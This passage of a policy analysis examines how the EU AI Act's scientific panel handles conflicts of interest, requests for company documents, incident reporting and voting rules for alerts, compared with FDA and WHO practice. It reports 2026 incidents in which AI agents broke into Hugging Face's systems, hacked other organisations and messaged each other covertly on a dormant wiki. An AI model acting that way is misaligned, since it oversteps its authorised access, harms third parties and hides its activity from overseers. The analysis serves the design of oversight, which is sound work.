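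Ahmed (2026) made sharper accusations on 25 September in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, an investigation for the British news site Byline Times. Ahmed alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies whose work the panel had assessed, and reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

Despite this acknowledgement, the UN may have known of conflicts and dealt with them properly. Kahl (2026) writes in *One Expert, Many Seats* that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed safeguards where necessary, including members' recusal from some matters.

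An indirect tie through a donor is weaker grounds for suspicion than a payment from the company. Much depends on what the donor stands to gain. Someone who still owns shares in an AI company profits if it does well, and so might want a reassuring report. A foundation that once gave the company a grant has no such stake, and may since have become one of its critics. Even a donor with shares would have to influence the members, which would be hard to do quietly with 40 people from many countries.

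The UN could answer much of the criticism by publishing the declarations and any restrictions it agreed with members. If it keeps them confidential, outsiders have to trust its assessment, and recent experience at the IPCC suggests they should be cautious. An IPCC standing committee reviews authors' declarations in confidence, and in March 2026 it reported finding no conflicts among the authors writing the next assessment. The Guardian later examined the 223 lead authors working on the volume about reducing emissions and identified 20 cases of strong concern, according to the National Herald's *IPCC authors linked to Saudi Aramco, fossil fuel interests*. Two authors worked for the oil company Saudi Aramco, and for one of them the IPCC listed only an honorary post at Imperial College London.

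Readers would want to know that an author of the IPCC's energy chapter works for an oil producer, but the committee kept its review private and did not tell them. The IPCC could still have had good reasons to include an oil company's scientists, who may know a great deal about energy systems.

Some experts also sit on several bodies at once. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the EU panel and is Co-President of LawZero, an AI safety non-profit he founded. LawZero has a grant of up to £697,756 from the Alignment Project, a British government research programme. Bengio is on that programme's advisory board, which the government says has no role in choosing who gets grants. Kahl argues that each institution may check its own appointment without considering how the roles affect one another, but does not accuse Bengio of anything.

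The programme's money comes partly from industry, so a researcher with one of its grants may have an indirect tie to companies that never paid them. If the researcher declared only the programme, readers of the declaration would not see that tie. Requiring every researcher to trace the origin of their grants would be unreasonable, but the Commission could trace the grants of the few members who draft an alert.

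### Choosing between the remedies

Excluding anyone with a current financial stake in a company is simple and requires little judgement, so it is a good rule for jobs, personal contracts and large shareholdings. The EU panel's rules are less strict about shares. Extending the exclusion to every grant and past job, as ICCL's position seems to require, would deprive the panel of much of its knowledge. ICCL is right that Europe has many excellent publicly funded academics, but few of them have tested an unreleased model, and national quotas already limit who can be chosen.

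Zenner's idea of balance across the group works well for the final vote. Because an alert needs 31 votes, a few members with ties to a company could neither push one through nor block one with broad support. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) made the idea more precise by proposing that each of the UN panel's working groups could include up to three experts with industry ties.

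Balancing interests across a 60-member panel helps little when one or two members choose the tests and draft the alert. The other members will mostly judge the evidence they are given, and may not notice what is missing. The panel's rules of procedure could therefore require drafters to state in the draft any ties to the company concerned or to its competitors, and require at least one drafter to have no such ties. Members would then see the relevant interests when they vote, without searching through 60 declarations.

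## How panels get information from those they monitor

Panel members with no ties to a company can still misjudge its model if they lack information the company has. The FDA's advisers benefit from a rule that companies must submit their trial data before selling a new drug. WHO's advisers depend largely on governments reporting their own outbreaks. The EU panel can request documents from companies but cannot compel them to comply.

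Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the panel sends its request for information to the Commission, which may, but need not, pass it to the provider. The panel must need the information for its tasks, and the request must be proportionate. The article cites the wrong paragraph of Article 68 for those tasks, and the error remained in the consolidated text of July 2026. It is almost certainly a harmless slip, since the implementing regulation cites the correct paragraph.

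### Asking for company documents

Articles 15 to 17 of the European Commission's implementing regulation set out how the panel requests information. Only the rapporteur for one of the panel's tasks can make a request, and at least a third of the members (20 of 60) must authorise it. An alert needs 31 votes. The lower threshold for requests seems right, because the panel can ask for information without accusing anyone.

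The rapporteur has to show that she cannot do her task without the information and that she is asking for no more than she needs, in amount, scope, level of detail and type. This is hard for an outsider. She may suspect that a company tested its model for cyberattacks before releasing it, but not know whether the results fill one spreadsheet or a thousand. The AI Office can call a request for all the results disproportionate, but if she asks for only one report, she may miss the information she needs.

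The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking the company's trade secrets into account. It has two weeks from receiving a complete request to make this decision and, as with alerts, can restart the two weeks by asking for more information. If it finds the request justified, it "may" prepare a decision for the Commission, but the regulation does not require it to. The two weeks do not include the company's time to reply, which the Commission sets for each request and the rules do not limit.

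Only the rapporteur and the contributors may read the documents, through a secure system and for a limited time. The rapporteur must first promise to use them only for the purpose she stated and explain how she will keep them confidential. If her answers suggest a security risk, the AI Office can refuse her access, which could leave it as the only reader of documents it collected at the panel's request.

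Companies' caution about sharing information with a panel is partly justified. A company's account of its model's weaknesses would help attackers and competitors, and the panel's members work at many institutions, some of which probably have poor computer security. A leak would also give every company a reason to resist later requests.

### Alerts without a rapporteur

It is unclear whether members who start an alert on their own initiative can use this procedure. They can prepare an alert without a rapporteur, and the Commission does not have to appoint one. If it does not, nobody is entitled to make the request, even if all 60 members support it.

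The Commission can probably appoint a rapporteur for an alert, because Article 68, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists alerting the AI Office first among the panel's tasks, though a strict reading might exclude these alerts from the procedure. The rule that rapporteurs earn fees only for tasks the AI Office requested also supports the broader reading, since it would be pointless if they had no other tasks. Most likely, members can ask the Commission to appoint one of them, and the Commission can lawfully refuse.

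Members who asked would reveal that they were preparing an alert before the panel had voted on it. The Commission would also choose the rapporteur after consulting the Chair, and might pick someone who knew less about the model or doubted the case. The panel's rules of procedure could reduce both problems if the Secretariat agreed that the member who starts an alert should normally become its rapporteur within a few days.

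Time may be a bigger obstacle. Suppose the three members in the hospital software example had asked for a rapporteur on 8 February 2027 to see the company's own tests. If the Commission took a week to appoint one, 20 colleagues took another week to authorise the request, the AI Office used its two weeks and the company had three weeks to reply, the documents would arrive on 29 March. In the original example, the panel sent its alert without them on 26 February, a month earlier.

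The members would usually do better to send the alert first, since they need only a reason to suspect a danger to do so. The AI Office could then request the documents itself, and the panel members who advised on the request would presumably see the company's answers.

### Voting on documents that most members cannot read

If the drafters received confidential documents before the vote, at most three members would have read them, so at least 28 of the 31 votes for the alert would have to come from members who had not. The regulation makes no exception that would let the other members read the documents for a vote, although every member has signed a declaration of confidentiality.

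The rapporteur could summarise the documents for her colleagues, but a summary detailed enough to persuade them might reveal what the company is entitled to keep secret. She could safely say that the company's tests had worried her, but probably not that the model had broken into the hospital program in nine of the ten. The regulation does not mention summaries, so a careful rapporteur would ask the AI Office what she may disclose. The AI Office, which also receives the alert, would then influence what the voters learned about the case for it.

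She could strengthen her position by listing "informing the panel's vote" as a purpose in her original request, since she may use the documents only for the purposes stated there. The AI Office might still object, but it would have accepted that purpose when it approved the request.

In competition cases, the Commission sometimes lets a company's outside lawyers and economists study another firm's confidential data in a "data room" and write a report for their client that leaves out the secrets. The AI Office could let the rapporteur do the same for the other panel members. The provider would want to check the report first, which would take time and give it a chance to dispute any sentence.

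Alternatively, the panel could vote on the public evidence alone. The alert would not need to reproduce the confidential documents, because the AI Office already has them and the rapporteur could tell officials which pages to read. This works if the public evidence is strong enough to win 31 votes. If the public evidence is weak but the documents are alarming, the alert could fail even though the three best-informed members were sure of the danger. They could still warn the AI Office informally, but it would have no deadline to respond.

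Few panel members could check a cybersecurity test themselves, so most would have to trust the specialists whether or not the documents were confidential. Normally, a sceptical member can still read the results and show them to a colleague who understands them. If the documents were confidential, she could do neither and might reasonably decline to vote, and a missing vote counts against the alert.

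### Reports, whistleblowers and tests

The panel can also use what companies publish, what it hears at its public hearings and what its members discover themselves. But much of the most useful private information goes to the AI Office.

Incident reports are the main example. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible ways to correct them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, gives providers five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The implementing regulation does not require the AI Office to pass these reports to the panel.

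Whistleblowers who use the AI Office's reporting tool also reach officials first. An employee could write directly to a panel member instead, but it is less clear that EU whistleblower law would protect them than if they wrote to an authority. The member would also struggle to verify a leaked document without showing it to anyone.

Panel members can test released models themselves. To test an unreleased model, they need the company's permission or an appointment by the European Commission as evaluators under Article 92 of the EU AI Act. An evaluator could learn far more than an outsider, but would be working for the Commission and could not freely share the results with the rest of the panel.

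Until August 2026, even the Commission depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models. Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (11 May 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson welcomed OpenAI's plan to give the Commission access to its new model. The Commission had met Anthropic four or five times but had not discussed access to its models. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, the Commission said that once its powers began in August, it would make sure it got access to Anthropic's Mythos model if it needed it.

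By 23 July Anthropic had let the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, examine Mythos, but it was still negotiating with the Commission, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. The Commission wanted to run its tests without endangering essential infrastructure or revealing anything sensitive to Anthropic. The panel had existed since 1 June, but for its first two months it could not have obtained documents through Article 91, even with all 60 members in favour.

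### Who knew about the 2026 incidents, and when

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show how information about a dangerous model comes out in practice.

| Incident | When it happened | Who made it public | What the Commission had received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI named its own models on 21 July | A notification before OpenAI's announcement |
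| Three organisations hacked by Anthropic's models | From April | Anthropic on 30 July | Word from Anthropic before its announcement |
| German-language wiki | Spring | Outside researchers; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | A report by 7 September |
| RubyGems, a software registry | May | Outside researchers on 11 September | No formal report by 18 September |

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had already told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 records of the attack but did not know which model was responsible. Its co-founder Clément Delangue wrote on X that the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because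 the agent was so sophisticated, according to DW.

OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for the attack, and said so publicly the next day. It told the Commission before it told the public, as The Indian Express reported, but the Commission can have had little more than a day's notice. The Commission has not said when it informed the panel, whose members may well have learned of the attack from the news.

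From 16 to 21 July, a panel member who read Hugging Face's announcement would have had good reason to worry but could not have written an alert. An alert must concern a particular model and give a point of contact for its provider, and nobody outside OpenAI knew which model was involved. A request for documents would have failed for the same reason, even if the Commission had already had the power to make one. The uncertainty ended only because OpenAI investigated and admitted responsibility.

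The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* complained that almost everything known about the incident came from OpenAI, the company responsible for it. This slightly understates the role of Hugging Face, which detected the attack and published its own account. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, also published an investigation in August, but it presumably needed OpenAI's cooperation to study the agents' behaviour and reasoning.

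Outsiders played a larger part in the other two OpenAI cases. According to TNW, OpenAI's agents used a dormant German-language wiki to message each other for two months, making about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found the activity, and Reuters' reporting, cited by TNW, says OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks before they said anything. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed on 7 September that the company had sent a report, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. He would not say when it had arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met the duty to report without undue delay.

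On 18 September Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Regnier's statement is better evidence, though Euractiv may have meant that the company did not report it at the time. Euractiv's main story is better supported, because a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems. The researchers who revealed that incident said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and that the agents had done harmless tasks and collected public information. If OpenAI is right, it may have had no duty to report, because the Act covers only "serious" incidents and is not very clear about what counts as serious.

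A company can also report only what it notices and is willing to admit. Neither the AI Office nor the panel is known to have discovered any of the four incidents. The researchers who found the wiki and RubyGems cases did so without legal powers, and many of the panel's members could do similar work.

Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that companies may not have to report future ones. TNW notes that Article 55 applies once a model is on the market, and that OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the attack was never released. A released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved, which makes it easier to argue that the duty to report applied. Herbosch's name is also on the panel's list of members.

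Lawmakers and lawyers have begun to discuss whether the EU should update the Act to cover models still in testing, according to MLex (2026). The Act's disputed exemption for testing already does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, also use the Hugging Face attack to argue for stronger information-sharing rules. A duty to report any escape that reaches someone else's systems, whether or not the model is on sale, would be simpler than arguing each time about which model did most of the damage.

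### Why the FDA's advisers see more

Under US law, a company that wants to sell a new drug must give the FDA full reports of its trials, including the disappointing ones. It normally also submits data on individual patients, so the agency's statisticians can redo the company's calculations. Access to this data allowed one of those statisticians, Tristan Massie, to dispute Biogen's reading of its aducanumab trials.

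Committee members rarely work with the raw data, but they can compare the company's analysis with the agency's. The EU panel's voters might get only the drafters' account of documents that the voters themselves cannot read.

The painkiller Vioxx shows how much this access can matter. In November 2000 the New England Journal of Medicine published a large trial by Merck, the drug's maker, that reported 17 heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx. The data Merck gave the FDA included three more, which the agency made public when its advisers met in February 2001. The journal did not warn its readers about the missing cases until December 2005. The advisers had better information than most doctors, yet Vioxx stayed on sale until Merck withdrew it in 2004.

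Once a drug is on the market, the FDA also depends heavily on companies to report problems. They have 15 days to report any side effect that is both serious and unexpected. But doctors and patients can report to the agency too, and its inspectors can visit factories and trial sites.

The EU could copy the 15-day deadline fairly easily, but the FDA's main advantage is its power to keep a drug off the market if the company withholds its data. An AI company can release a model in the EU even if the AI Office has seen none of its raw test results, and it loses no sales while officials decide what to ask for.

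### How WHO hears of an outbreak

WHO cannot enter a country to investigate without its government's consent, so the International Health Regulations rely on governments to report their own outbreaks. A government must assess a worrying event within 48 hours and notify WHO within 24 hours of deciding that it meets the criteria. It must then keep sending details such as laboratory results and the number of cases and deaths. Governments have a reason to delay, since reports can reduce trade and tourism.

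The Regulations therefore let WHO use other sources, including news reports, doctors and other governments. Before acting on such a report, WHO must ask the affected state to verify it, and the state must give at least a first reply within 24 hours. If the state refuses to cooperate, WHO may share what it knows with other countries when the danger is great enough.

The COVID-19 outbreak in China tested this system at the end of 2019. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the handling of COVID-19 for WHO's member states, reconstructed the events in its 2021 report. On 30 December the health authority in Wuhan sent hospitals urgent notices about pneumonia cases of unknown cause, and the notices soon appeared online. WHO learned of the outbreak the next day from public sources, including a statement on the Wuhan authority's website. It asked China for verification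 on 1 January 2020, and Chinese officials provided information on 3 January.

The reviewers concluded that these procedures were too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus. They wanted WHO to be able to publish information about an outbreak without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice. In the 2024 amendments, the member states did not give WHO that right to investigate.

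A delay of two or three days is still shorter than in the Hugging Face attack, whose source remained unknown for five days after the public announcement. WHO, however, knew which government to ask. For attacks by an unidentified model, the AI Office could borrow the 24-hour deadline and ask each of the roughly ten companies with the most advanced models whether its agents were responsible and whether it had checked. A company could be fined for a false answer, and if it honestly replied that it didn't know yet, officials would know to keep asking it. The panel could propose this arrangement now, without the 31 votes needed for an alert.

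### Evidence from developers

The UN's AI panel has no power to obtain documents, so it must rely mainly on published evidence. Tucker and colleagues criticised its preliminary report for relying heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them, even though the report itself warned that developers conduct many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Their examples were benchmark scores and forecasts of how quickly the length of tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling. They wanted the panel to explain how it corrects for the source of such evidence.

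This criticism is fair, but the panel could not simply have used better evidence, because companies often have the only test results for a model before its release. Without any of this material, the report would have had little information on the newest models. The panel could still have marked which results came from a developer, which an outsider had repeated, and which nobody else could check. Considering what the company stood to gain would also help. A developer that announces a high score on a coding benchmark is advertising its product, but one that admits its model attacked another company probably isn't.

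The EU panel would face the same problem with documents it obtained through Article 91, because the company would have written them. The threat of a fine discourages false answers, but it does much less to prevent badly designed tests or flattering summaries. Drug companies also run most of their own trials, so the FDA examines the underlying data. An EU rapporteur should therefore ask for the detailed records of a test as well as the company's report on it, and explain in the request why the report alone is not enough.

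## Voting rules and the cost of false and missed alerts

The panel will usually have to vote before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous, so it may send an alert about a harmless model or fail to send one about a dangerous model. The worse a false alert is compared with a missed one, the surer members should be before they vote to send an alert.

### How sure the panel should be

Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, F the cost of a false alert and M the cost of a missed one. If the panel sends an alert, its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × M. Sending the alert is better when

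p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M).

If a false alert and a missed alert are equally bad, the panel should send an alert when it thinks danger is more likely than not. If a missed alert is twenty times as bad as a false one, the threshold falls to 1/21, or about 5%. This is compatible with the AI Act, which requires only a "reason to suspect". A panel that used this threshold would often send false alerts. About 20 of every 21 alerts sent exactly at the threshold would concern harmless models, though sending them would still have been the correct decision.

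F and M are hard to estimate. F includes officials' time, the company's legal bills and any customers it loses if the alert becomes public. M is only the harm that an alert would have prevented, which may be far less than the harm the model could do. Suppose M would be 20 times F if the AI Office were certain to act in time, but there is only a one in ten chance that it will. M is then twice F, and the threshold rises to a third. F would probably fall too, but by less, since officials must evaluate every alert. Experts therefore have good reason to send fewer alerts to a regulator that rarely acts on them. M is also close to zero when officials are already investigating, as they were after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

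The formula also leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence. Canen (2024) studied FDA committees using a model in which members hear evidence and choose when to stop and vote. For the EU panel, another week of testing is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision and the delay would do little harm.

### What a majority of all members requires

The formula sets how sure each member should be, not how many members must agree. If all 60 members thought there was a 6% chance of danger, all 60 should vote for the alert, even though each would think the model was probably harmless. In practice, many people will vote on whether they believe the model is dangerous, which sets the threshold at 50%. The panel could reduce this problem by wording the ballot question as "Is there enough reason to suspect a danger that the AI Office should look into it?"

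Even if everyone used the 5% threshold, a majority vote would ignore how worried each member was. Suppose 20 members who understand cyberattacks put the chance of danger at 20%, and the other 40 put it at 1%. The average is just over 7%, which is above the threshold, but the alert gets only 20 votes and fails. Arguably, the specialists' estimates should count for more than the others', which would put the average even further above the threshold.

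Members who don't vote make an alert even harder to pass. Because the EU rule counts all members, an alert needs 31 yes votes even if only 45 of the 60 members take part, which is 69% of those voting. If all 60 voted and each had a 55% chance of voting yes, independently of the others, the alert would pass 74% of the time. If 15 didn't vote and the other 45 each had the same 55% chance, it would pass only 4% of the time.

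The next table compares the 31 votes needed for an alert with the 20 needed to request documents, assuming that all 60 members take part and vote independently.

| Chance that each member votes yes | Chance of at least 20 votes | Chance of at least 31 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 97.5% | 18% |
| 55% | Over 99.9% | 74% |

On these figures, a small change in members' opinions greatly changes an alert's chance of passing. Lowering the requirement to 20 votes would let almost any plausible draft through. Even a draft that each member had only a 30% chance of supporting would get at least 20 votes about a third of the time.

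But the members would not vote independently, because they would all read the same draft and rely mostly on the same few tests. If half of all drafts are convincing and each member has a 75% chance of supporting them, while the other half are unconvincing and each member has a 15% chance, the average is still 45%. Nearly every convincing draft then passes and nearly every unconvincing one fails, whether the rule requires 20 votes or 31, so the chance of success is about 50% and depends far more on the quality of the draft than on the voting rule.

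A large majority is also less reassuring when its members rely on the same evidence. The Condorcet jury theorem holds that a large majority will almost certainly be right if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. But a hidden flaw in the drafters' test can mislead all 60 members at once. A second test by people who had no part in the first would be more reassuring than another 20 votes.

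### Voting strategically

The theorem also assumes that people vote for whatever their own evidence suggests. In *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) showed that it can be irrational for everyone to vote this way, even when all the voters want the same thing.

A vote only matters when it changes the result. On a jury that must be unanimous to convict, a juror who privately doubts the defendant's guilt can change the result only if all 11 others vote to convict. If they do, they presumably saw something that convinced them, so she may decide that her doubts are mistaken and vote guilty as well. If every juror reasons like this, they may convict someone several of them privately thought was innocent.

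Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *Convicting the Innocent* that requiring such jurors to be unanimous can produce a high risk of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals. The risk of convicting an innocent person may grow with the size of the jury. A later paper, *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg*, uses the term "Jury Paradox" for a related result, that under unanimity this risk never shrinks to zero, however large the jury.

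The same reasoning applies to an alert. Suppose each of the 60 members has run a separate, equally reliable test, and one member's result is reassuring. Her vote decides the outcome only if exactly 30 of the other 59 vote yes. If the others are voting on their own results, 30 tests were alarming and 30, including hers, were reassuring, so the results cancel out. If she thought before any testing that the chance of danger was above 5%, she should vote yes despite her result.

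If an alert needed only 20 votes, a member with an alarming result would have the opposite problem. Her vote would matter only when 19 others had voted yes and 40 had voted no. There would then be 20 alarming tests, including hers, against 40 reassuring ones, so she should probably vote no. Lowering the number of votes needed could therefore make each member more reluctant to vote yes, and produce fewer extra alerts than the table suggests.

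I doubt that many scientists vote like this. They also talk to each other first, which weakens the theory's conclusions. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) shows that if jurors can communicate beforehand, or if a failure to agree leads to a mistrial, there are conditions in which they can rationally vote on their own evidence. Under those conditions, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule. The EU panel's members can compare their tests before voting, and can vote again on a better draft if the first one fails. A member with a reassuring result should therefore show it to her colleagues instead of trying to work out what their votes would imply.

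### Seeing how others vote

Until 2007, members of the FDA's drug committees voted aloud, one after another, usually in the order they sat. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, a member the chair called on first said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." The FDA worried that early votes were swaying later ones. From 30 July 2007, members voted at the same time, at first by raising their hands and from 2009 mostly by machine.

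Three groups of researchers have compared votes before and after the change. They disagree about its size, but all found fewer unanimous votes afterwards.

| Study | Questions voted on | Unanimous before | Unanimous after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urfalino and Costa (2010), *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* | 121 | 45% | 36% |
| Newham and Midjord (2019), *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* | 813 | 48% | 29% |
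| *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* | 1,091 | 45% | 26% |

The committees may have considered harder cases after 2007, so the figures alone do not show that members had been copying each other. Newham and Midjord tried to separate the two explanations with a statistical model of 10,466 votes. They used the votes after 2007, which nobody could copy, to estimate how members judge evidence on their own, and the order of the votes before then to estimate how far members followed their colleagues. They found that about half of members took the votes already cast into account, but only about 9% of the votes cast in sequence differed from what the member would otherwise have chosen. Presumably, the votes already cast usually agreed with the member's own opinion or were too mixed to change it.

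Of the temporary committee members, 55% took earlier votes into account, compared with 38% of regular members. This difference matters for the EU panel because its members have barely begun to work together.

Urfalino and Costa are more cautious about copying. In their sample, the share of votes with a majority of at least 75% rose only from 69% to 71%, which suggests that experts who see the same evidence often agree anyway. In the few cases where the transcripts show someone switching during a vote, the switch followed a colleague's remarks or a renewed discussion. However, the transcripts would not show people who quietly changed their minds before their turn.

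By contrast, *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* found that in meetings of the panel on heart and circulation devices from 1997 to 2005, members who spoke later were more likely to vote with the minority. The pattern held under both voting methods. But the study included only votes with a minority, so it left out any meeting where everyone had followed the first speakers.

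The change may have improved the discussion as well as the vote. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* analyses transcripts of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016. After 2007, members covered a wider range of topics, asked each other more questions and shared the speaking time more equally. The paper attributes more than half of the fall in unanimity to this broader discussion. Its explanation is that members who can't see a respected colleague's vote before casting their own have more reason to ask beforehand what that colleague thinks.

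The committees' advice also seems to have improved. Companies or the FDA later withdrew 6 of the 70 approved drugs that committees had recommended before the change, and 5 of the 145 recommended after it. Among drugs that had no boxed warning (the FDA's most serious kind) when they went on sale, the share that later received one fell from 33% to 9%. But newer drugs had had less time for problems to emerge, and when the researchers allowed for this, only the fall in new boxed warnings was statistically significant. Every committee switched at once, so there was no comparison group, and the FDA was tightening its conflict-of-interest rules at about the same time.

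An expert on copyright who knows little about cyberattacks may do well to copy a security researcher's vote, but he would do better to hear her reasons and then decide. The panel would also learn more from his vote if he did.

The European Commission's regulation leaves the method of voting on an alert to the panel's rules of procedure. If members voted by replying to a group email over a week, they would recreate the FDA's old system, with the added problem that members who saw 31 early votes in favour could stop reading. The Secretariat could instead collect the votes and reveal none until the deadline, while members kept discussing the evidence. This might lead to more abstentions, which count against an alert on the EU panel. In Urfalino and Costa's sample, abstentions rose from 0.5% to 4% of votes after the FDA changed its system.

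### Letting a minority raise the alarm

The panel cannot lower the number of votes an alert needs, but the Commission could by amending the regulation, with the member states' approval. It might let 20 members send an alert.

This would help most when few members understood the danger. The panel's 60 members cover many subjects, and perhaps only ten or fifteen could judge a new kind of cyberattack themselves. Under the present rule, they would have to persuade at least 16 colleagues who could not check the work. Because the AI Office examines every alert before it acts, the panel's vote is like the first test in medical screening, which should miss very few cases even if it sends some healthy people for a second test.

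It is not hard to find 20 like-minded people on a panel of 60. Some members work for organisations that campaign about AI's dangers, and a group of them could send repeated alerts to an office with a small safety team. Companies would soon dismiss each alert as the work of a faction. They would find it much harder to dismiss an alert backed by a majority, particularly one that includes people known to be sceptical of such warnings.

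A weaker right for the minority would avoid most of these problems. Twenty members could send a notice to the AI Office, which would have to answer within two weeks but would not have to involve the AI Board. If officials rejected the notice, the members could use the answer to improve their case and then seek a majority. Such a notice would be useful after a vote like the one in 2022, when members voted nine to six against declaring an emergency over mpox, because a large minority had reasons that deserved an answer.

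### Graded alarms and lost trust

A yes-or-no vote hides how strongly people hold their opinions. FDA committee members used to vote aloud, and they sometimes revealed this with answers such as "yes, with restrictions" or "a small yes". In February 2005, a few months after Merck had withdrawn Vioxx, a committee voted 17 to 15 that the drug's benefits and risks supported its sale. Urfalino and Costa reread the transcript and found that four of the 17 had agreed only on conditions, such as a lower dose. Without those four, the vote would have been 13 to 15.

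Panel members could vote on a scale. Urfalino and Costa describe how the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, considered in 1992 whether FDA advisers should vote on a scale such as one to nine. The Institute rejected the idea as "too novel and formalistic" and preferred to make members decide one way or the other.

FDA leaders have disagreed about whether advisory committees should vote at all. Pink Sheet's *No Vote, No Mandate?* reported that former Commissioner Robert Califf, who favoured discussion without a vote, called yes-or-no decisions on a single question "gladiator votes". *FDA officials argue for retaining advisory committee votes* (Eglovitch, 2024) reported that in February 2024 other FDA officials defended votes because voting makes a committee's views clear.

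A regulator can also issue the alarm itself at several levels, as WHO now can with its "pandemic emergency". Levels let experts express moderate worry without exaggerating it, but each level needs a clear meaning. The US government introduced a five-colour scale for terrorist threats in 2002. It never used the two lowest colours for the country as a whole, gave the public little idea of what to do at the others, and dropped the scale in 2011. If the EU panel had a lower level of alert, officials might treat it as permission to do nothing, and members might choose it to avoid an argument.

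The panel could get most of the benefit without new levels by keeping the yes-or-no vote on whether to send an alert, asking each member to estimate the chance of serious harm, and attaching the range of answers. Officials would then respond differently to an alert backed by 31 people who put the chance at 5% than to one backed by 31 who put it at 60%.

Stating the odds would also help with false alarms, which are bound to be common if the panel follows the formula. People seem to respond less to warnings that are often wrong. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more Americans in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. Officials who investigate every alert may be less prone to this than families deciding whether to take shelter, but their time is also limited. This loss of trust should be counted in F, the cost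 of a false alert. If it doubled F in the earlier example, the threshold would rise from about 5% to 9%, still far below an even chance.

An alert that gives a 10% chance of danger has not failed if the model turns out to be harmless. Over many such alerts, officials could check whether about one in ten of the models was dangerous. But at one or two alerts a year, this would take more than a decade, and few of the original members would still be on the panel by then.

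## Public and confidential deliberation

Anyone who watches an FDA committee vote on a drug can see which members thought it too dangerous. The EU panel could vote on an alert without outsiders ever hearing of it. WHO falls between the two, because its Emergency Committee meets in private but WHO then publishes a statement.

### What each body makes public

Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, FDA committees must normally meet in public. They may close part of a meeting for certain reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or patients' privacy. The FDA posts the briefing papers shortly before the meeting, with confidential passages removed, and posts a transcript afterwards.

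WHO's statements give the committee's advice and usually its main reasons, but not who said what. When the committee was divided over mpox in July 2022, the statement set out the arguments on both sides without naming anyone.

Article 12 of the European Commission's implementing regulation requires the EU panel's Secretariat to publish the members' names, CVs and signed declarations, the rules of procedure, and the participants and conclusions of hearings. The Secretariat must also publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, unless that would disclose confidential business information, trade secrets or "strategic interests of the Union". The article does not require it to publish minutes or votes.

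| | FDA committees | WHO Emergency Committee | EU panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | Open, with closed sessions for protected information | Closed | No duty to open them |
| Individual votes | Published with names | Not published | No duty to publish |
| Record of the discussion | Transcript | Summary in a statement | No duty to publish |
| Advice | Public at once | Public after the meeting | Public, with exceptions; unclear for alerts |

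The regulation does not define "strategic interests". The phrase could reasonably cover an opinion that describes a weakness in Europe's power grid. But an official could also stretch it to cover an opinion that embarrasses a European AI company or might upset trade talks with Washington.

### Whether anyone would see an alert

Article 12 covers "opinions or recommendations" that the panel gives in its tasks under Article 68(3) of the AI Act, but does not mention qualified alerts. Alerting the AI Office is the first task listed there, and an alert must give the panel's reasons, so it is natural to call it an opinion.

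Some of the regulation's wording counts against this reading. It deals with alerts in a separate chapter, which requires a secure interface and does not mention publication. Its rule on hearings refers to the panel's tasks under "Article 68(3) and 90", which suggests that alerts are separate from the tasks in Article 68(3), although another paragraph of the same article mentions alerts "or other tasks", which implies that alerts are one of the tasks. The drafters also included the members' CVs in the list of items to be published, and could easily have added alerts.

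The wording slightly favours publication, but I expect officials would keep an alert confidential at least until they had decided what to do about it. The Secretariat handles publication, and the AI Office is half of the Secretariat.

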